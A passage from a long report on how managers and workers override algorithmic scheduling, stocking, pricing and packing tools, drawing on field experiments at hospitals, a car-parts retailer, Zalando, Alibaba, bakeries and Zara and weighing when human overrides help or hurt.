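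An employer can estimate how many overrides are repairs of this kind by correcting the records, rerunning the software on past weeks and comparing the new drafts with the rosters that managers published. If the new draft already gives Thursday to somebody other than Maria, the manager's edit made up for bad data. The edits that are still needed come from the manager's judgement, and those are the ones worth testing against the tool. Asking managers for a reason code would also help. If a manager has entered "not available" for Maria twice, the system could prompt the manager to update her record.

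### What a cost-minimising roster leaves out

Even with correct records, an optimiser can produce a poor roster if its criteria leave out something that matters. One that counts only wages and staffing shortfalls gives the same score whether Maria works every Tuesday or works Tuesday this week and Sunday the next. Lynn and colleagues note that software which adjusts staffing to sales and customer demand can produce unstable schedules, which affect workers' health and their children.

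An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap suggests that unstable schedules cost the shop money too. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes the trial, which ran for nine months in 2015 and 2016 in 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago. Researchers selected 19 of the stores to try five changes. Shifts had fixed start and end times, and staff worked the same shifts from week to week. A core group got at least 20 hours a week. Stores received extra money for staff at times when the researchers' analysis showed a shortage. Employees could also swap shifts through an app, which managers used to post or remove shifts.

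Productivity in the 19 stores rose by 5.1% relative to the others. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour costs fell by 1.8%. For comparison, retail productivity grows by about 2.5% a year. Managers could decline any of the changes, so the 5.1% includes stores that made few of them. An estimate that accounts for how far each store adopted the programme is 16.4%, but depends on more assumptions.

Employees in the 19 stores were better at turning visitors into buyers and at selling expensive products. One manager explained that somebody who works every Tuesday knows which promotions run that day and which signs to put up. The labour savings came from employees arriving on time, not from shorter hours. Employees could plan childcare and bus trips around a shift that stayed the same.

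The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from steadier shifts. The extra staffing money could have raised sales on its own. The trial also tested scheduling practices, not AI software or overrides. Even so, it points to shift stability as a factor that an optimiser will leave out unless somebody adds it to the formula.

A retailer can easily make a scheduling optimiser account for moved shifts by adding a charge for each one. Suppose one draft costs $10,000 in wages and moves 40 shifts from their usual times, while another costs $10,150 and moves ten. An optimiser that counts only wages picks the first. With a charge of $10 per moved shift, the totals become $10,400 and $10,250, and the optimiser picks the second. Deciding how much to charge is harder. In a shop that sells $100,000 of goods a week at a margin of 30%, a gain in sales as large as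 Gap's would bring in about $1,000, easily covering the extra $150 in wages, but another shop might gain much less.

One chapter of Kwon's dissertation, written with Raman, suggests that flexible scheduling may be a key driver of store productivity. Another, also with Raman, argues that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand but can increase lateness and absence. A manager who edits the draft schedule to give an employee her usual Tuesday shift may therefore make the schedule better or worse, depending on how much Tuesday's demand has changed. The software records an override that raised the wage bill in both cases.

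### A fairness-audited scheduler in Taiwan

Hospitals have more reason than shops to include fairness in the scheduling formula, because somebody has to work every night and weekend. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a system at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. Eight departments with 156 nurses made their schedules by hand from January to June 2023 and with the AI system from July to December.

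The system first predicts how much work each nurse can take on, using 18 inputs that include fatigue and recent workload. An optimiser then builds a monthly schedule in which every shift must have enough qualified nurses, nobody may work more than five days in a row, and nobody may go from a night shift to a day shift the next day. Among the schedules that meet these rules, it searches for the one with the best weighted score. Even workloads count for 30% of the score, nurses' preferences for 25%, the mix of experience on each shift for 20%, compliance with labour rules for 15%, and avoiding too many or too few staff for 10%. A retailer's optimiser would usually give the most weight to staffing levels and cost.

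The hospital audited fairness by dividing junior nurses' share of unpopular shifts by their share of the workforce. A ratio of 1 meant a proportionate share, and the hospital accepted anything from 0.80 to 1.20. Nurses with less than three years' experience made up 26.9% of the staff. They worked 42.1% of the night shifts before the launch, a ratio of 1.56, and 27.4% afterwards, a ratio of 1.02. The ratios for weekends, overtime and consecutive nights also fell, to between 1.01 and 1.04.

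Other measures improved as well.

| Monthly averages | By hand | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on a schedule | 32 | 6 |
| Schedule error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Rule violations per schedule | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Nurses' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Managers' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.7 |

By the third month, 148 of the 156 nurses had adopted the system. This figure does not measure adherence, since a nurse can use the system every month while the ward manager rewrites half of what it produces. The remaining rule violations suggest that people were changing the schedules. Shia and colleagues say the optimiser guarantees that every schedule it generates obeys the strict rules, yet schedules still had an average of 0.7 rest-period violations, down from 8.4. Either the guarantee failed or people introduced the violations later,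 through edits, swaps or cover for sick colleagues. A log of changes made after the draft would show which, and whether managers had good reasons.

The study had no control group. Shia and colleagues decided against randomization because the launch covered the whole hospital and nurses in different groups could have influenced one another. They argue that the large effects and the consistent results across departments make other explanations less likely. This is convincing for the time spent on scheduling, since little else could cut it from 32 hours to six, but less so for satisfaction, because nurses also received training, explanations and a new committee to oversee fairness, any of which could have made them more satisfied.

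The counts behind the fairness ratios are also odd. They show junior nurses working exactly 69 shifts in each of the four categories before the launch and exactly 49 in each afterwards. They also list 190 consecutive night shifts before the launch but only 164 night shifts. Until someone explains these numbers, the claim that the system completely eliminated the bias against junior nurses is less well supported than the precise ratios suggest.

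### Whether explanations change what planners accept

The Taiwanese system shows nurses which factors led to their assignments. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, so a nurse might see how much three recent night shifts lowered her predicted capacity. About half the nurses, 82 of 156, looked at these explanations regularly, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. The correlation was 0.456, so the two measures shared about a fifth of their variation. Explanations may have made nurses happier with the system, or nurses who already liked it may have been more willing to read them.

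*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a prototype with 12 ward managers and assistant ward managers and four nurses at one hospital. The prototype suggested six changes to an existing shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift had too many staff. Each participant saw one set of suggestions with brief reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one set without.

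Explanations made almost no difference to acceptance. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in their decisions. Yet most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice. An employer that relied only on staff opinions of the explanations would have wrongly concluded that they increased acceptance.

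Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed explanations, they spent an average of 65% of their time looking at the shift plan, down from 73% without explanations, and a larger share looking at the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. If so, explanations could increase automation bias, because managers would notice a wrong suggestion by looking at the plan. More confident participants accepted fewer suggestions, which fits Logg and colleagues' finding that experienced professionals discount advice.

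The prototype also forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. In some versions, a shaded band around the forecast line was wider where the forecast was less certain. Participants scored 0.94 or more out of 1 at picking out the days that needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 at finding the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a note on the screen about how to read it.

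Adding the band lowered participants' average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is unreliable, but these planners often couldn't tell which forecasts were. One asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A tool could leave out the band and recommend the spare staff directly, for example one extra nurse on the late shift.

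With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of explanations on acceptance. The ward was fictional, the researchers drew the uncertainty bands by hand, and bad decisions could not harm patients or colleagues. The experiment measured whether people accepted the suggestions, but not whether they were right to accept them. It is still better evidence about explanations than the correlation from Taiwan, because every participant worked both with and without explanations.

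### Consulting staff, publishing fairness rules and leaving the draft open

For *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues held four focus groups in German-speaking Switzerland in 2024 with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff. Eighteen named fairness and participation as priorities, and 16 wanted flexibility, such as swapping shifts or scheduling themselves. Thirteen thought AI could make scheduling fairer or more efficient, while eight worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. The participants volunteered in response to flyers, so the proportions don't represent Swiss nurses in general. The discussions were also about what people expected from AI, and they may react differently to an actual schedule that gives them a shift they don't want.

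*AI-Mediated Participation and People Sustainability* (Virgillito and Ledda, 2026) describes a private 192-bed hospital in Italy where nurses kept leaving and arguments over shifts were getting worse. The hospital introduced Dream-Shift, which drafts rosters from staffing rules and nurses' stated preferences. Participation was central to the rollout, and staff could discuss and negotiate the drafts in a Nursing Practice Council. Dashboards tracked matters such as how night shifts were distributed.

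Before the change, nurses often suspected favouritism because they couldn't see how managers reached their decisions. Afterwards they could see which rules blocked a request. "At least I know why I have that shift," one nurse told the council. Ward managers, who had taken the blame for every unpopular shift, spent more time explaining the constraints and looking for alternatives. Nurses also found the process more predictable, because they saw drafts earlier and had a set way to ask for changes.

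This evidence is qualitative. Virgillito and Ledda attended six council meetings between March and September 2025, read internal documents and noted informal comments on the wards. They used the hospital's staffing figures as background and made no causal claims. Nurses who distrusted the council may have stayed away from its meetings or kept quiet during them. The study also covers only the early months, when a new system gets more attention from management than it will later.

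Staff had less influence in Taiwan. Four nurse managers and two specialists in clinical computing agreed on the weights for the schedule. The 13-member committee that reviewed fairness alerts each month included eight nursing managers but only one elected nurse. All 156 nurses had an hour of training before the launch. Adoption was still almost universal, so the case gives little support to the idea that a hospital must consult widely before nurses will use a scheduler. However, nurses may have had little choice, since the whole hospital switched at once.

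None of these studies compared wards that consulted staff with otherwise similar wards that didn't. Renggli and colleagues cite earlier research by Shiri and colleagues, which found that digital software for participatory scheduling improved employees' sleep and their control over their schedules, but had no effect on psychological distress or conflict between work and home. A hospital with eight departments could learn more by introducing its system one department at a time in random order, and consulting staff first in four of them. Eight departments are few, but the comparison would separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of the software.

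Employers have practical reasons to consult staff even without such a trial. Staff who see their own records before the launch can correct details such as Maria's class and Tom's lapsed certificate. They also need to know what the employer will do with the results. One participant in the German-language prototype study worried that a personnel department could use optimised schedules to justify cutting jobs. Nurses who fear this have a reason to withhold information that would improve the schedules, and a written commitment from the employer might help more than another on-screen explanation.

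Fairness rules are easier to judge if the employer publishes both the rule and the result. Taiwan's ratio is a good one to publish because it is easy to understand. Junior nurses are 27% of the staff and work 42% of the nights. The system's individual explanations can't replace this figure because, to protect privacy, they show nurses only their own data. A nurse can learn why she has a night shift but not whether her colleagues have fewer. Rollwagen and colleagues also warn, citing earlier research, that explanations can make an unfair system seem fairer. Nurses in Taiwan rated fairness at 4.2 out of 5 after the launch, up from 2.9, but that rating is no substitute for correct counts of who worked which shifts.

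Publishing a rule also lets staff object to it. An equal share of night shifts may be unfair to a nurse recovering from an illness, and granting each nurse the same share of requests may be unfair if one wants a day off for a funeral and another for a concert. Planners in the prototype study gave this as a reason for a person to check the schedule, since somebody has to weigh colleagues' wishes when several feel strongly.

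The sites differed in how much of the schedule they left to people. The prototype left the planner in charge of the plan and suggested single changes, which the planner could decline. One participant preferred this to a finished plan from the AI, and others also described its advice as a starting point. Dream-Shift and the Taiwanese system drafted the whole schedule. This saves more time, but people still have work to do. The Taiwanese software needed about 13 minutes to compute a monthly schedule, so people presumably spent most of the remaining six hours collecting requests, checking the draft and changing it.

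The Italian council showed how people can change a draft roster openly. In one case, Dream-Shift produced a roster that met most preferences, but it also showed that granting one request for a weekend off would leave a small group of nurses with most of the night shifts in the following weeks. The council arranged a temporary swap and attached a rule to it, such as priority for the affected nurses in the next cycle. Everybody could see the reason for this override and its drawbacks. The next draft can include the promised priority if the hospital enters it in the system. Otherwise, if it is only in the minutes, a manager will have to remember it and edit the roster by hand, as Maria's manager does every Thursday.

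## Field experiments with a spare-parts retailer, Zalando and Alibaba

Several retailers have carried out a random selection of the recommendations that staff had rejected, as Amazon could do with disputed shifts. These experiments show when staff's changes are likely to be more accurate than the tool's recommendations. Other firms have used their staff's overrides and forecasts to improve their tools.

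### Spare parts the buyers refused to drop

Car-parts retailers carry a lot of stock that sells slowly. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which don't fit other models, and a driver whose car has broken down will go elsewhere if the part isn't on the shelf. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, these retailers sell through their stock only about once a year.

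*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a spare-parts retailer in the United States. The retailer's AI tool used local car registrations, the weather and product histories to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged weak sellers for removal. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

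For 12 months the retailer ignored some of the buyers' overrides. For each part, it picked about 15% of the stores at random and removed the part there, as the tool recommended. The rest kept the part, as the buyers wanted. The researchers could then compare the same part in different stores, so differences in how well parts sell overall didn't skew the comparison.

The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority. The evidence for the gain on new parts is stronger than that for the overall loss. The gain is significant at the 1% level in all of the study's robustness checks, while the overall loss is significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

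The experiment tested only overrides in which buyers kept a part that the tool recommended removing, so it can't show whether buyers do well when they drop a part that the tool would stock.

### What a short sales history hides

Keeping a part on the shelf is worthwhile if

expected sales per year × profit per sale > yearly cost of holding the part.

The retailer put the annual holding cost at 25% of what it paid for the part. A part that costs $40 and sells for $80 therefore costs $10 a year to hold and earns $40 when it sells, so it needs to sell more than once every four years to be worth stocking. The tool has to distinguish a part that sells once every two years, which the store should keep, from one that sells once every ten, which it should drop.

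Years of records from hundreds of stores make this easy. But suppose ten stores have stocked a new part for three months. If each store sells one every two years on average, there is a 29% chance that none of them has sold any yet. If each sells one every ten years, the chance is 78%. A record with no sales is consistent with either rate, and the tool has little other data.

Early sales can also be a poor guide to later demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. An independent retailer may sell almost none of a part until the warranties expire, and then sell many. A tool that projects early sales forward would recommend dropping the part just before demand rises.

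Buyers can find out sooner which parts are failing, because the manufacturers that supply the retailer also supply the dealers and already know. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time. This information is private in the strict sense, but if the retailer could get dealers' orders from its suppliers as data, the tool could use them and the buyers' advantage would probably shrink.

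### When store owners lean on the managers

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, describes Choi, Forker and colleagues' study of a car-parts retailer. An average store has room for about 25,000 of the retailer's nearly half a million parts. A model recommends which ones to stock, and a handful of managers can override it. The study covers overrides in both directions. It used the retailer's records and did not randomize anything, so its assessments of the managers' decisions are estimates.

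In one product category, managers overrode 48% of recommendations and made the right decision 53% of the time. In 38% of cases they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they might have improved. So only about one in five overrides was right. If every mistaken override replaced a correct recommendation, the model alone would have been right about 80% of the time.

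Even so, managers improved on the model when it had little history to use, as with new parts, and when demand was volatile. But they overrode it only slightly more often in those cases than in others. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to just over 50%.

Pressure from independent store owners made some overrides worse. The retailer supplies these stores as well as its own, and their owners are careful with cash and tend to see the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model no more often for independent stores than for company-owned ones, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores reduced what the store stocked, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. Many of the parts that managers left out would probably have sold.

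The managers made those overrides to accommodate owners who would have to pay for the stock, not because of private information or algorithm aversion. A more accurate model would not remove that conflict. Choi and colleagues suggest selling on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it.

More experience with the task didn't guarantee better overrides either. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the same research, reports that analysts with a dedicated role in planning the range made worse decisions than generalists. It also says that the value of overriding depends greatly on access to varied information that the model can't capture. Generalists may have made better decisions because they hear more of this information.

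The finding about volatile demand is less certain. At another retailer, Revilla and colleagues found that people improved AI forecasts most over long horizons and when uncertainty was low, and least over short horizons when uncertainty was high. The results may differ because people can find out about some causes of uncertainty, such as a part that a supplier expects to start failing, but can't predict others, such as how many customers will want yoghurt tomorrow.

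### Zalando's managers and their discounts

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets most prices without waiting for approval. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should bring the most profit. It works within limits, such as how far a price can move in a week, because forecasts are less reliable for prices the company has rarely tried.

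Category managers can then lower the price further. Each is responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they propose the same discount in every country, even where customers would pay more. Pricing managers approve the proposals in batches that can include thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. During the period studied, the managers' changes covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

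*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these discounts at random. Three of the four authors work for Zalando. The researchers first ranked the managers' proposals by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. To limit the commercial risk, the pilot blocked only proposals from the lower half of this ranking. The later experiment blocked proposals from both halves.

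In both experiments, the researchers assigned each group of similar products to a single condition. If one black boot had lost its discount while a similar one kept it, customers might have switched to the discounted one, and the comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the higher price.

| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | Pilot: lower half of the ranking | Later experiment: all proposals |
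|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | Up 30% | Up 14% |
| Units sold | Down 65% | Down 39% |
| Revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Profit | Up 237% | Down 13%, not statistically significant |

The last column shows effects only for products that managers had discounted, because the later experiment also included many that they had left alone.

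Thin margins can explain how profit in the pilot rose so much while sales fell. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €50. At a manager's price of €52, the company sells 100 and makes €200. At €68, it sells only 35 but makes €630. The percentage increase is large because the jackets earned so little at the discounted price. The pilot's profit figure applies only to the products in the pilot.

The later experiment's average result was unclear because the effect of blocking discounts depended on their rank. Blocking discounts in the upper half of the ranking reduced profit on those products by 32%. Blocking those in the lower half raised profit by about 10%, which could be due to chance. Zalando could therefore keep most of the value of its managers' judgement by blocking only the discounts that its software predicts will do badly.

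This success raises doubt about whether managers' overrides depend on private information, since software that can predict which overrides will improve results already has much of the relevant knowledge. Huelden and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require private information. The guardrails stop the optimiser from making some large discounts that its own forecast supports, but a manager can exceed them. The manager's agreement then makes it safer to act on an uncertain forecast, even if the manager knows nothing that the software doesn't.

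Managers sometimes cut a price because a product is overstocked, and a coat that nobody buys at the higher price in October may need a much deeper discount in January. Two weeks was too short to measure that loss, so both experiments may overstate the profit from blocking overrides.

In the talk *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, Zalando pricing specialist Gouttes (2024) gives other reasons why people have to intervene. Pricing managers are accountable for each country's financial targets. They also have to coordinate prices with marketing and logistics, and they know about events missing from the data, such as a competitor's campaign or a football tournament.

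Zalando has changed the optimiser to make this kind of steering easier. The old version took every country's targets as constraints and solved for about 900,000 products at once. This was slow, and sometimes there was no solution because the targets conflicted. The new version prices each product in each country separately, trading off immediate revenue against long-term profit. Pricing managers choose a single number that sets this trade-off for their country, which lets them control how aggressively the company discounts without editing thousands of prices. A chart shows them the financial result to expect from each value.

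### Predicting which boxes packers will reject

Packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used software that told them which box to use and what order to pack the items in, so as to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. They usually took a larger box, and the change slowed them down.

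The researchers distinguish "information deviations", in which the packer knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution, from "complexity deviations", in which the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly. In the first case, a packer may see that a winter coat will squash flat and fit in a smaller box. In the second, a packer who has to fit nine odd-shaped items into a tight box may give up halfway and fetch a bigger one, because the instructions are geometrically correct but take too long to carry out.

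Sun and colleagues did not try to make packers comply. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and changed the packing algorithm to prescribe a larger box for those orders from the start. This uses more cardboard whenever the packer would have managed with the smaller box. If *q* is the probability that the packer would switch, the change is worthwhile when

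*q* × cost of the delay > (1 − *q*) × cost of the extra cardboard.

If a delay costs nine cents and extra cardboard costs three, the algorithm should prescribe the larger box whenever *q* is above 25%.

Over two weeks in 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. The test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. For the packages the model had picked out, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) give the rates as 30.1% and 24.5% in a summary of the paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, a fall of almost the same size.

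Packing time is better evidence than the switching rate that the change helped, because an algorithm that recommends what people were going to do anyway will raise adherence even if nobody works any better. At Alibaba, packing also became faster. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports an estimate that the change could save the company more than $2.6 million a year, because the savings from fewer delays would exceed the cost of bigger boxes.

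Amazon's planners also wanted fewer manual changes, but they intended to achieve this by limiting what managers could do. Alibaba used packers' changes to learn about its algorithm and still let the packers choose another box.

### Adding workers' forecasts to the algorithm

Alibaba inferred what its workers would do from their past behaviour, but a firm can also ask them. Kohei Kawaguchi (2021) tried this with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area, whose workers decide which products go into each machine. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi built an algorithm that chose each machine's products every week and updated its estimates from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations.

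The algorithm did not do so in the field because, on average, the workers didn't follow it. HKUST (2022) reports that they gave the extra work as their main reason, even though they had incentives to increase sales. A worker has to change the products in a machine by hand, and an algorithm that learns by trying different drinks requires many changes. Some of these changes will fail, which gives the algorithm useful data but earns the worker nothing.

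Kawaguchi also tested a version that included the workers' own sales forecasts. It made them slightly more willing to follow the recommendations, especially if they were experienced or the company delegated more to them. The forecasts may have improved the recommendations, or workers may have been more willing to accept advice they had contributed to. The recommendations may also have moved closer to what workers already planned, which would raise adherence without improving anything, as could have happened at Alibaba.

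Two other studies give better evidence that a firm can gain by building human judgement into a model. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes "Human-Guided Learning", which combines planners' judgement with the model's predictions during training and repeatedly adjusts the weight on each. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than established methods, including the usual practice of letting planners adjust the finished forecast.

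Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Each model used that person's past pricing to recommend a price for each new order. It lacked anything the salesperson had just learned from the customer, but showing salespeople their own model's price still increased profit, because people price inconsistently from day to day and consistency mattered more to profit than the missing information.

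Retraining a tool on human decisions is risky because those decisions also determine what data the tool gets. Gouttes gives an example from Zalando, which never discounts its best-sellers heavily. Its model therefore has no data on how they would sell at half price and has to extrapolate from slow sellers. The test data have the same gap, so testing the model won't reveal a bad estimate. Remedies include randomized price tests and a fixed limit on discounts for the best products.

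A theoretical study by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, summarised in CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), suggests that the timing of overrides matters for this reason. Early on, a manager who tries different prices gives the algorithm more varied data to learn from. Later, overrides are most valuable when they correct the algorithm's errors. In both periods, the manager's judgement has to differ enough from the algorithm's to be useful, without being so biased that it undoes what the algorithm gets right.

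### Bakers with other aims

Some staff override a forecast because they have a goal other than accuracy. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, examined more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery business. Staff quickly came to rely on its AI sales forecasts, and forecast errors fell. Overrides made the errors larger, so by the usual measure the staff should have left the forecasts alone.

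But the forecasts also became lower over time, and sales fell with them. The system was designed to reduce forecast error and so avoid unsold bread, but the most accurate forecast isn't always the best number to bake. If a loaf sells for €4 and costs €1 to make, the bakery loses €1 on each unsold loaf and €3 of profit on each customer who leaves without one. It should therefore bake enough to meet demand on about three days in four. If it bakes only enough for median demand, it will run out on about half of all days.

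Sales data can then make the problem worse. If 100 people want a loaf and the shop has baked 90, the till records 90 sales. A model trained on those records will treat 90 as the demand, so the next forecast will also be too low. A baker who made 110 loaves would score badly on accuracy, but would serve every customer and reveal the true demand of 100.

*When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025), a later study involving two of the same researchers, draws on staff interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. It found that the bakers overruled forecasts deliberately, using what they could see and sense on the spot, which the system didn't take into account. They also acted on motives that are central to their craft but make no sense in terms of economic efficiency.

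An employer can't judge an override of the second kind by its effect on forecast error or profit. A baker might, for instance, want full shelves at closing time because empty ones look like poor service. The firm has to decide whether this is worth some wasted bread, and a better forecast won't settle that question. If the firm agrees with the bakers, it can set a minimum quantity in the system so that they don't have to override the forecast every evening.

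### Giving discretion over some decisions and not others

The car-parts figures show how much a firm can gain by limiting overrides to the right products. Suppose 100 parts, ten of them new, would each earn $100 a year if the retailer always followed the tool. Overrides raise the profit on each new part to $123 and lower it on each of the others to $91. The total falls from $10,000 to $9,420, a 5.8% drop that is close to the loss Kesavan and Kushwaha measured. If buyers may override the tool only on new parts, the total rises to $10,230.

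A part's age is a good basis for such a rule because the retailer knows it in advance and the buyer can't change it. "Local knowledge" is a poor basis because anyone can enter it as a reason. The rule also needs an end date for each part, since the buyer's advantage will probably disappear once the tool has a few years of sales data from enough stores.

Zalando's method of predicting which overrides will do well assesses each discount using the company's own forecast, so a manager who has spotted a trend that the forecast misses will appear to be wrong. If the car-parts retailer had screened overrides this way, it might well have blocked its buyers' best decisions. A firm could check for this problem by letting through a random 5% of the overrides it would otherwise block and seeing how they perform.

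Firms could also give discretion to particular people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than choosing at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

Finding those people takes a lot of data. A manager whose overrides are right half the time by luck has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right. In a firm with 50 such managers, about three would look talented after 20 overrides each. The firm would need to test anyone who looked talented on new decisions before giving them more discretion.

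Another approach is to have the person and the tool make different decisions. For the car-parts retailer, George Mason University suggests that buyers could choose which products the company carries, and the algorithm could then decide which stores get them. Buyers would use what they hear from suppliers to choose the products, and would no longer have to review thousands of combinations of part and store.

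An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows that the task best left to people can be the one that looks easiest to automate. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave the agency's analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists than with the managers' lists. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points. Based on these results, the agency should let managers assign the cases and add the suggested dates.

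## Pricing at Zara and stock allocation at Tapestry

Companies can also try to change how staff use their discretion without taking any of it away. When the fashion retailer Zara made the figures on managers' screens easier to understand, the managers followed their tool more often. Researchers found what seems to be the opposite at Tapestry, which then owned the Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman brands. Staff there were more willing to follow an algorithm whose reasoning they could not understand than a simple one.

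### Zara's old rule for clearance sales

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, one manager and a small committee decide every week which prices to cut and by how much. Zara divides its clothes into groups, such as women's basic shirts, and each group into price categories. Prices can't rise during the sale, and categories that merge at the same price must stay together until the sale ends.

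Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe how managers made these decisions before they had a pricing tool. A weekly report gave the remaining stock in each category and its "rotation", which is how many weeks the stock would last at the current rate of sale:

rotation = remaining stock ÷ sales per week.

Managers usually cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale, and they aimed to sell at least 90% of it. They also cut prices to merge categories, which left them fewer decisions the following week. This saved a lot of work because Zara had more than 200 categories in 20 groups of women's clothes at the start of the winter 2010 sale.

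The rule clears the shelves but can reduce revenue. Suppose a country has 600 shirts left with eight weeks to go, and sells 50 a week at €20. At that rate the stock would take 12 weeks to sell (its rotation), so a manager following the rule cuts the price. At €12, customers buy 75 a week, and all 600 shirts sell for a total of €7,200. At €20, only 400 would have sold, but they would have brought in €8,000, which is €800 more.

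Merging categories quickly can also reduce revenue, because the retailer can no longer charge more for the clothes that customers want most.

### A tool that managers could overrule

Zara's tool forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale, within the company's pricing rules. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it in other countries in stages until 2012. The company considered human oversight important and left the final decision with the country managers. Zara expected them to follow the tool's recommendations voluntarily because their bonuses rose with revenue.

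After the 2010 rollout, managers often didn't follow the tool's price recommendations. The main analysis uses the winter 2010 sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries. In some countries Zara owned the stores, and the managers for those countries worked together at its headquarters in Spain. They had to use the tool but could override it. In the other countries, franchise companies ran the stores, set their own prices and could ignore the tool.

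| Winter 2010 sale | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Manager followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often overrode the tool by cutting a price that it recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

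Adherence can be much lower than this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company from Fisher and Raman's book *The New Science of Retailing* (2010). A year after the company introduced an inventory tool, its experts were overriding more than 80% of the recommendations. Fisher and Raman thought the company had focused on improving its forecasts and done too little to understand how its managers behaved. The case suggests that staff don't always accept a tool as they get used to it, though it doesn't show that the experts were wrong to override this one.

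### Looking for the old rule in the overrides

Zara's records show which prices managers changed but not why. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suspected status quo bias, so they worked out what the overrides would look like if managers were still using the old rule. Managers would override more often when stock was going to take longer to sell. They would also override more often when a group had many categories, because merging some of them would save work. But a heavy workload could also reduce overrides, if managers with too many prices to set accepted the tool's recommendations.

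The researchers tested these predictions with a two-step Heckman regression. The first step estimates the probability that a manager departs from the recommended price, and the second estimates how far the price moves when one does. Both steps adjust for the country, the product group and the week of the sale, so the result can't be due to a manager who distrusts all software or a type of clothing that is always hard to price. Managers merge categories as the sale goes on, so the researchers measured each group against the average for that week because the passing of time could otherwise have looked like an effect of workload.

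In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell raised the chance of an override by 2.3% (from an average of 39.0% to about 39.9%) and the average size of the departure by 10.8%. For franchises, the increases were 1.8% and 5.2%.

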